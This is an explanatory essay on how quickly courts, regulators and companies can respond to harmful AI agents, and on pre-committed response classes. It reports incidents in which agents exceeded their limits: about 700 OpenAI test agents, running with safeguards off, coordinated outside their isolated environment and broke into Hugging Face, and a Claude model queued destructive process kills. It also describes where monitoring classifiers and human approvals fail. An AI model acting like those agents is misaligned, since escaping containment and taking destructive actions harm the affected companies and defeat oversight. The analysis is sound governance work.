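# Whether law and institutions can respond in time to AI that acts at machine speed, and the proposals to fix responses in advance

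## How fast AI systems act, how long remedies take, and what a response class is

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies use agents mostly to write and run software, and increasingly for customer service, sales and finance. When an agent causes damage, courts, regulators and legislatures can order somebody to stop it, but they work through filings, hearings and votes, which take from hours to years. Lawyers, AI developers and governments disagree about whether those institutions can act in time. They also disagree about whether it would help to decide before an incident what to monitor, what measurement should trigger action, and who may then do what.

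Definitions of an agent differ on whether a person may approve each of its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any system, in software or hardware, that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This includes drones and copies that an agent makes of itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent more loosely, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A system can meet this definition even if a person approves every step. The legal difficulty starts when nobody approves each step, because a harmful action can then take effect before anyone responsible for the system knows of it.

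An agent acts at machine speed when it acts too fast for a person to review each step first. This depends on the limits of human attention as well as on fast hardware. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

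The same post describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were not working on their own code. Developers with something to lose might refuse more often. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it matters because a faster agent produces more requests per hour.

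In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Software can therefore review an AI system's actions before they happen, even when they come too fast for a person to review. In one case at the company, its model Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. When a classifier misses a command, as this one did for 11% of those in the experiment, people find out afterwards or not at all.

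Most agents worked under closer supervision than this in the most detailed usage data, which run from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or its user interrupted it, though at the peak one stretch in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents on the company's public interface, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and the figures predate the change of default. They suggest that the legal problem arises in a small share of cases, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions.

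### Two delays

People who call the law too slow for AI may mean that new laws take too long to write or that existing laws take too long to use. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the first of these the pacing problem, which he explained in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation.

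The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Its example is a rule that sorts models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the rule's threshold. Writing the rule earlier would not simply solve the problem, because governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench a useless or harmful rule, and one that waits for more may leave people exposed.

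The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Lawmakers then postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Agents came into wide use in the meantime, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they fit the Act poorly because its drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

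Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. The US Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman Brothers' collapse. Constitutional amendments are slower and far less predictable. Most amendments to the US Constitution took between nine months and four years to ratify after Congress sent them to the states, but the Twenty-sixth, on the voting age, took 100 days and the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay, took over two centuries. These figures exclude the time it took to build a majority in Congress.

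Using an existing law can take anywhere from hours to years. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day a plaintiff asks for it, in some circumstances without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction, which holds until trial, requires notice to the other side and usually takes weeks or months. A final judgment often takes years. Agencies with emergency powers can act about as quickly as a judge. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes but four and a half months after the first.

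The second count is more instructive because the agency had the power to ground the aircraft all along but, by its own account, had no evidence linking the two accidents until 13 March. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. A faster legislature would not help a plaintiff who has a good claim but cannot yet show whose agent did the damage.

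### Where the time goes

Any response to a harmful system has four stages. Somebody must notice the harm (detection), establish which system caused it and whose it is (attribution), choose a measure they have the authority to impose (decision), and put it into effect (execution).

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that human administrative capacity limits enforcement of any law, so authorities discover only some violations and may never detect the rest. Organisations may also be unaware of many of their own AI agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have agents running without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge, but they offer no count.

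Attribution is further along technically than legally. Blycha and colleagues explain that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and held valid credentials, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the person who granted its authority had the right to do so. They call this the legal attribution gap. It is a particular obstacle for courts, because an injunction must be directed at a person or company.

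Most complaints about slow institutions concern the decision stage, where both delays can occur. A decision may take an afternoon if a statute already gives an official the power to act, but otherwise it has to wait for the legislature.

Executing an order against an AI agent is often easy when one company runs the agent on its own machines. It is harder when copies run elsewhere or the agent resists. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In that situation, even a prompt and lawful order can have no effect.

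If the harm accrues at a steady rate and the stages follow one another, the damage done before the stop is

H = r × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄)

where H is the total harm, r is the harm per hour, and T₁ to T₄ are the hours spent on detection, attribution, decision and execution.

In an invented example, an agent breaks into 100 customer accounts an hour. The bank needs five days (120 hours) to notice, 12 hours to trace the agent, 24 hours to get a decision and 4 hours to cut the agent off. By then, 160 hours have passed and the agent has broken into 16,000 accounts. The table shows what happens if advance planning shortens the decision to one hour, if better monitoring shortens detection to six hours, or both.

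| Invented scenario | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution | Total hours | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 12 | 24 | 4 | 160 | 16,000 |
| Faster decision | 120 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 137 | 13,700 |
| Faster detection | 6 | 12 | 24 | 4 | 46 | 4,600 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 23 | 2,300 |

A near-instant decision saves only 14% of the accounts if detection takes five days, but it halves the loss if detection takes six hours. Deciding in advance therefore helps most when an institution already detects harm quickly. The AI Act took forty months, or about 29,000 hours, from proposal to entry into force. If nobody has the legal power to act and the decision stage takes that long, it would far exceed every other delay in the table.

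The steady rate is a simplification that often understates the harm. If the agent's rate of break-ins doubles every 24 hours, perhaps because it copies itself, it breaks into about 9,600 accounts during the 46-hour response instead of 4,600, and about 3,300 during the 23-hour response instead of 2,300. The stages can also overlap. A company that sees an intruder on its network can cut the connection without knowing whose agent it is, and leave attribution for later. Lowering r helps as well as shortening the delays, because a measure that only slows the agent still reduces the harm it does before the slow stages finish.

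### What a response class contains

A response class is a package of five things fixed in advance: a metric, a threshold, who may act, what they may do, and when the measure ends or comes up for review. The metric is the quantity or event that people watch, and the threshold is the value or finding at which a response becomes permitted or required. Together they form the trigger. For the bank in the example, a response class might look like this (also invented):

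| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Metric | Customer accounts that one agent enters without permission, per hour, according to the bank's access logs |
| Threshold | 50 in any one hour |
| Who may act | The duty officer of the company that hosts the agent |
| What they may do | Suspend the agent's credentials and network access, but not delete the agent or its records |
| End or review | The suspension lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator renews it in writing |

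At 100 break-ins an hour, the agent would cross this threshold within 30 minutes. The bank would know only if a person or program were reading the logs, so a trigger does not by itself remove the detection delay. It does shorten the decision, because the officer can check a number without arguing about what it means. It also reduces how much attribution is needed before acting, because the officer only has to know which agent to suspend. A court can decide later who pays, which is why the records must survive. The last row limits the harm from a wrongful stop, which continues for as long as the stop lasts. The formula leaves out this harm because it covers only harm done before a stop.

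A company or government makes a pre-commitment when it binds itself now to act on such a trigger later. A graduated response is a series of response classes ordered by severity, from slowing a system to shutting it down.

Some products already use small versions of responses fixed in advance. Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The metric, threshold and measure are all explicit, and software applies them without delay. But the measure returns the decision to a human reviewer, whose attention fades with every request, according to the company's own evidence.

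Whoever writes a response class has to know beforehand what trouble will look like. In the bank's case, an agent that emptied one very large account would never reach the threshold of 50. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same problem with emergency kill switches. The designer must anticipate and specify the events that trigger them, which will often be impossible for agents working in novel situations. They also doubt rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier safe state, because an irreversible action can't be undone that way.

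"Response class" is not a settled term. Most writers refer to tiers, severity levels, trigger points or graduated measures, and few spell out all five parts. Chatham House, the British policy institute, proposes pre-agreed "red lines" that would trigger set protocols if crossed. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) pairs thresholds with "pre-planned safety mitigations". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has asked for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. Legislators have put some of the same parts into shutdown bills.

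In their frontier safety policies, AI developers promise to apply stated safeguards once a model reaches stated dangerous capabilities, an approach often called "if-then commitments". The terms vary by developer. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capabilities, Anthropic uses numbered safety levels, and others use risk levels or thresholds. Most of these policies measure what a model could do, which a developer can test before release, whereas the bank's response class is based on a count of what an agent has already done. A capability trigger can fire before any harm occurs, but only if the tests find the capability, and Bengio and colleagues report that current tests do not find dangerous capabilities reliably.

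## Arguments over whether law can keep pace and whether to decide in advance

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. A driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener accepted that people can in theory always criticise and change what a machine does, but he worried that they might work out what was wrong long after the machine had finished its task.

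Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who does not know that they should stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. In another example, which hardly involves speed, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Both are failures of detection. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a failure at the decision stage, in which a boy who has set a broom to carry water might drown while he searches his master's library for the spell that stops it. Writing a response class in advance is like finding that spell before starting the broom.

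Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to improve as fast as the machines' performance. This is much harder to achieve than fixing responses in advance, which he did not propose. His essay also gives a reason to distrust automatic rules, including automatic shutdowns, which carry out their instructions literally. Magic in old stories grants what the wisher said, not what he meant, and Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points by sacrificing national survival.

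In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a similar problem that unfolds over years. When a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible, introducing them in small steps and learning quickly from inexpensive mistakes.

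Advance commitment is another partial way out of this dilemma. A government can commit to a response while change is still easy and let later evidence determine whether the response applies. It then has to know what evidence would matter, but does not have to predict whether that evidence will appear. It must also keep the practical ability to act. If a hospital can no longer run its pharmacy without an AI system, few officials will switch the system off, even if it crosses the agreed threshold.

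### Acting early or holding back

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for acting early in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Complexity theory studies systems whose many interacting parts can turn a small fault into a large failure. For instance, a power cut can take down internet connections, and their loss can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect similar cascades as companies connect AI agents to financial markets and essential services.

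Their central claim is that when harm spreads from system to system, the cost of delay multiplies, while the cost of an early precaution often just adds up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fault doubles the number of affected systems every day and that each one costs $10,000 to repair. After ten days, one faulty system has become 1,024, and repairing them all costs about $10 million. A precaution costing $50,000 a day would have cost $500,000 over the same period, so it would be worth taking even if the chance of the fault were only about one in twenty.

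Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to be willing to act on incomplete evidence. A regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, without waiting for the final report.

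This reasoning depends on an analogy with epidemics and power grids. Kolt and colleagues do not measure how often AI failures cascade, and they acknowledge that systems with few outside connections probably pose less severe risks. The harm from intervening can also compound, because shutting down an AI system that many others depend on can start another cascade. The argument therefore supports early, limited measures better than early shutdowns.

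In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislatures should mostly leave new technologies alone. He would rely on the general law of property, contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), which judges adapt case by case. He describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it badly. For example, the Catholic Church praised the printing press before it banned books, and Senate hearings in 1954 frightened American comic-book publishers into censoring themselves.

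Some of Dickinson's objections apply to response classes. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it, and that large companies influence the rules and can afford to comply with them, while small ones may not be able to. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. A requirement to monitor agents around the clock, with an officer always on duty, could have a similar effect on small AI companies. Dickinson also describes "ossification", in which agencies face so many procedural steps and likely lawsuits that they avoid updating their rules. Such an agency might leave a threshold in force for years after it stopped measuring anything useful.

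Dickinson's history is a less convincing guide to physical or financial damage, because most of his examples involve fears about ideas and morals. One of his legal examples also counts against his own remedy of case-by-case adjustment. In the 1980s the US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deter hacking, and its vague wording later threatened to make criminals of people who had only broken a website's terms of use. Dickinson fairly blames the statute, but adjusting it case by case took longer than most legislation does. Lower courts had disagreed about its meaning for decades when the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

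Martin Hilbert, a social scientist at the University of California, Davis, thinks the main weakness of relying on tort law is that it is slow. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) agrees with Dickinson that existing law can usually decide who is responsible for an AI system's behaviour, because people chose its objective, training data and uses. But lawsuits take years. The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a 2023 case about harm to a young social media user, reached its verdict in 2026. Using OpenAI's estimates, Hilbert calculates that about 630,000 ChatGPT users and 2 million messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure suggests how many people could be at risk in any week while a case is pending, though the signs do not prove that ChatGPT harmed any of them.

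Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute can test AI systems but cannot order a recall. Regulators with real enforcement powers each cover only one field, such as medical devices or consumer finance. Hilbert proposes a specialised agency that would approve the riskiest systems before release and leave the great majority to ordinary law. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media. His agency would act earlier than a court, but approval before release does not stop an agent that misbehaves afterwards.

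Defenders of tort can reply that a lawsuit affects behaviour long before it ends, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But tort offers much less protection when a court cannot establish whose agent acted, when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or when money cannot repair the harm. General law also has faster tools than damages, including the temporary restraining order. Dickinson's case is therefore stronger against detailed statutes about particular technologies than against a short, general law that lets an official suspend a dangerous automated system for a few days. He accepts legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", and such a law might qualify.

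### Slow legislatures and fast executives

Many constitutional lawyers see some delay in lawmaking as a protection. The US Constitution requires two chambers to agree on a bill and gives the president a veto, so a frightened majority cannot easily act on its first impulse. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1926 that the framers separated the powers of government to prevent arbitrary power, not to promote efficiency. On this view, a legislature that could respond to AI at machine speed would be alarming in itself.

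According to Dickinson's history of printing, the English Crown at first punished authors and printers after publication, but found this too slow because many copies of a seditious pamphlet could circulate before officials caught anybody. It therefore licensed printers and had censors read books before they appeared. The Crown was right that copies spread faster than punishment, and it used that fact to justify censorship. This precedent suggests that an accurate claim about speed does not by itself justify the power a government wants.

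Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that both speed and delay have a place in government. He wanted the executive to handle emergencies and to be led by a single president, because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". He also wrote that quick decisions in a legislature more often do harm than good, since disagreement there encourages deliberation and restrains the majority.

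Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that in an emergency judges and legislators should defer heavily to the executive, because it has better information and can act sooner. They doubt that fear distorts officials' judgement as badly as critics claim, or that emergency powers usually outlast the emergency. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion now restrain presidents more than law does.

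Justice Robert Jackson gave the classic reply in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Jackson suspected that the framers had expected emergency powers to "kindle emergencies". An official who gains authority by declaring a crisis has a reason to find one, and voters judge the declaration only later, often without seeing the evidence. Disputes over pandemic powers revived this disagreement. The speed advantage that Posner and Vermeule see in the executive is also smaller with AI than with an invasion or a riot. A president may decide faster than Congress but cannot review thousands of actions an hour, and executive discretion does not speed up detection.

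A response class can combine the two approaches. The legislature debates the trigger and the limits of the power beforehand, when it has time, and an official then acts quickly within them. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed something similar for terrorism in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). The executive could act at once, but its powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them by larger and larger majorities. A response class answers Jackson's concern only if outsiders can check the trigger. An official who can act on a general finding of "serious risk" has almost as much discretion as Posner and Vermeule would give.

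### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle beforehand what people may do, from standards, which leave a judge or official to decide afterwards. A speed limit of 75 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Montana used such a standard for daytime driving from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court held it too vague to enforce.

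Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules are more expensive to write, because somebody must investigate and decide before any case arises. Standards are more expensive to use, because people must predict what an official will decide and the official must work it out each time. If a rule costs R to write and a to apply, while a standard costs S to write and b to apply, then over n cases the rule is cheaper when

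n(b − a) > R − S.

In ordinary law this favours rules for conduct that happens often. Speeding is common enough to justify the effort of setting a speed limit, but a rare kind of accident may not justify writing a rule.

Fast harm changes the calculation because b includes the damage done while officials deliberate. Suppose an agent causes $2 million of harm an hour, and applying a standard takes 24 hours longer than applying a rule. The delay adds $48 million of harm per case. A rule that cost $5 million more to write would pay for itself the first time anyone used it, even if that happened only once in a decade. Deciding early saves time because officials do the slow work of investigation and argument before harm starts to accumulate.

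The saving depends on the rule being good. Every rule covers some cases it should not and misses some it should cover. The threshold of 50 accounts, for example, would miss an agent that emptied one large account. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and whether officials settle its content in advance are separate questions. Drafters can therefore reduce such errors by writing a more complex rule, such as one that counts money as well as accounts, but they cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

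Kolt and colleagues prefer standards for this reason, as does Dickinson, although they disagree about almost everything else. Dickinson trusts courts to apply broad principles to new facts. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to have discretion to act without a list of the exact information that would justify it. That discretion is in tension with their call for speed, because an open-ended power lets a regulator act early but also lets a company argue for days about whether the power applies. A law could use a rule to trigger a temporary measure, such as suspending the agent, and a standard to decide later whether to continue it. The company would then make its arguments while the measure was in force.

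### Why a promise to act is tempting to break

Writing a rule does not ensure that anyone will follow it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained that a sensible official may abandon a good plan because it is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best choice when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams. Patents pose the same problem. An inventor needs the promise of a monopoly before doing the work, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent.

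In their two-period model, officials choose policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives sets

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, made at the start, satisfies a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The additional term is the effect that expecting the later policy had on people's earlier decisions. By the second period those decisions, x₁, are fixed, so the official has no reason to consider the term. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how expectations about them shaped earlier decisions, not because the official is short-sighted.

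An invented case shows how this might work with AI. A developer can spend $3 million on safeguards, without which its agent will cross a danger threshold. Shutting the agent down would then cost the public $10 million in lost services and the developer $8 million, while leaving it running would cost the public $6 million in damage. An official who decides after the threshold is crossed, and wants to minimise public losses, will leave the agent running. The developer expects this, so it skips the safeguards and saves $3 million. If the official had to shut the agent down, the developer would spend the $3 million to avoid losing $8 million, and the public would lose nothing.

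In this case the commitment works best when nobody ever has to carry it out, but it can still be better than no rule if accidents happen. If an agent with safeguards accidentally crossed the threshold with probability q, the binding rule would cost the public an expected $10 million × q, which is less than the $6 million lost without the rule as long as q is below 60%.

The threat changes the developer's behaviour because the developer can anticipate it. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational people, not against nature. A software fault does not become rarer because a government has threatened to punish it, so committing to a response in advance can still save time but has no deterrent effect on the fault. An official who abandons the commitment when the time comes loses both the time saved and any deterrence.

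A response class is what the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls an "activist" rule, one that tells officials in advance how to respond to different circumstances. Other rules, such as "no flood relief, period," apply whatever happens. Conditional rules suit AI better, but an official who wants to avoid acting can dispute each condition. Governments can make promises harder to break by putting them in a statute, giving the decision to someone who would not be harmed by a shutdown, or having software carry out the first step. A company that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it, and some AI developers have done so.

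### When to act before a review

Even a credible rule needs a sensible threshold. Suppose an alarm goes off and officials must either intervene at once or wait for a review that will establish whether it is genuine. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, C the cost of a needless intervention and L the harm that waiting would allow. If officials intervene, they lose C when the alarm is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If they wait, they lose L when it is true, so the expected loss is pL. They should intervene when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

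p > C/(C + L).

The formula includes the losses from an intervention only when the alarm is false. When the alarm is true, the review would lead to the same intervention, so those losses would occur with or without the review.

If an agent might be causing $2 million of harm an hour and a review takes 48 hours, L is $96 million. (These numbers, like those below, are invented.) A shutdown that would cost $10 million if needless is justified when p exceeds 10/106, or 9.4%. Throttling the agent, or slowing it down, would cost $0.1 million if needless and is justified when p exceeds about 0.1%. Officials therefore don't have to be nearly certain of harm before they act, and a cheap measure can be justified even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

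The next step is to find p, which is usually far lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are true, so p is about 1%. That justifies the throttle but not the shutdown, because the expected cost per alarm is about $0.94 million for waiting, $0.1 million for throttling and $9.9 million for shutting down.

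A better detector would help mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Catching every dangerous case instead of 99% would barely change p, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to below about 0.1% would raise p enough to justify the shutdown. A second test could do the same. If officials throttled the agent and then ran another test with the same accuracy, a second alarm would raise p to about 50%. This calculation supports a graduated response, but it assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. Two AI classifiers trained on similar data may well be wrong about the same cases.

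The calculation also assumes that both measures avert all of L, which favors the throttle. If a throttle averts only a fraction f of the harm, the threshold becomes C/(C + fL). With the numbers above, a throttle is still worthwhile if it averts at least about 11% of the harm. Officials who can choose only one measure must also consider the harm that a shutdown would prevent but a throttle would not.

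Faster reviews raise the thresholds, because L grows with the time that a review takes:

| Measure | Cost if needless | Lowest p that justifies it, 48-hour review | Lowest p that justifies it, 4-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | $10m | 9.4% | 56% |
| Throttle | $0.1m | 0.1% | 1.2% |

If review takes four hours, an alarm that is true 1% of the time does not justify even the throttle. A government that kept a judge or technical panel on call would therefore need less power to act without one. This is a reason to invest in faster institutions as well as automatic triggers, and people who fear emergency powers could ask for faster review as well as delay.

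The formula depends on estimates that people can manipulate. An official who claims that waiting could cost $10 trillion can justify a $10 million shutdown even if the probability of that loss is one in a million. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for events that have never happened. C is also hard to measure, since it should include damage from a government misusing the power or from staff ignoring alarms after thousands of false ones. Agreeing on the estimates publicly in advance makes it harder to choose numbers to justify a decision already made.

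Companies face a different distortion because they may pay for a shutdown without paying for most of the harm. If the developer in the example bore the whole $10 million cost of a needless shutdown but only 5% of the damage, its own L would be $4.8 million. It would wait until p passed 68%, while the public would want it to act at 9.4%.

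## AI incidents of 2026, timed from first action to official response

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly had to choose between stopping a test and letting it run while staff looked into an alarm. During one of these tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Both companies have since published dated accounts, so much of the breach can be timed to the minute.

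### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off its products' usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' records with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

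Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, dates the first to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. Over those 107 hours and 46 minutes, the agents averaged one action about every 22 seconds. Hugging Face later corrected its description of the duration, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for only about two and a half of them.

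The agents took an action about every 22 seconds for four and a half days. A person could type commands at that pace, but not for that long without sleep. Reviewing the commands would be harder, because a reviewer who had to approve each one would face 163 requests an hour. Few of Anthropic's paid testers still refused a dangerous command after 50 requests, a number these agents would reach in about 18 minutes.

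The daily counts also varied widely around the average. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze, lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. On the busiest day, the agents acted about every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), so the counts measure activity better than damage.

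According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The 13-hour figure comes from logs. Unnamed people cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack, though their estimate is hard to check. To prevent the worst of the intrusion, Hugging Face would have had to notice it, decide what to do and act between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning.

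Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so on Monday 13 July at the earliest. Both could be right if the first signals arrived on Saturday and nobody understood them until Monday. According to noze's summary of the company's timeline, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority. Weekend cover was probably part of the problem, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

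Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the recorded actions ended that afternoon. METR found that many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and there were about half as many recorded actions that day as on 11 July. Hugging Face's response therefore explains only part of the decline. If those runs had continued, the weekend's delay might have harmed the company more.

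Hugging Face also lost time working out what the agents had done. It used AI to analyse the logs in hours instead of days, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. Advance planning that concentrates on who may shut a system down can easily leave out this preparation for the investigation.

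### Eleven days to attribution

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not whose system or which model. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave before it published its full report.)

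On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, but had not yet connected it to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

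| Event | Date (UTC) | Days after first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded action | 9 July, 02:28 | 0 |
| Agents extract data from Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 2.1 |
| Last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 | 4.5 |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | 16 July | 7 |
| Alarm at OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 10.4 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 19 July, 17:37 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 11 |
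| OpenAI makes a public statement | 21 July | 12 |
| OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 26 August | 48 |
| Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI | 9 September | 62 |

OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. METR did not check this, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline start from the weekend of the attack, which could give the impression that OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

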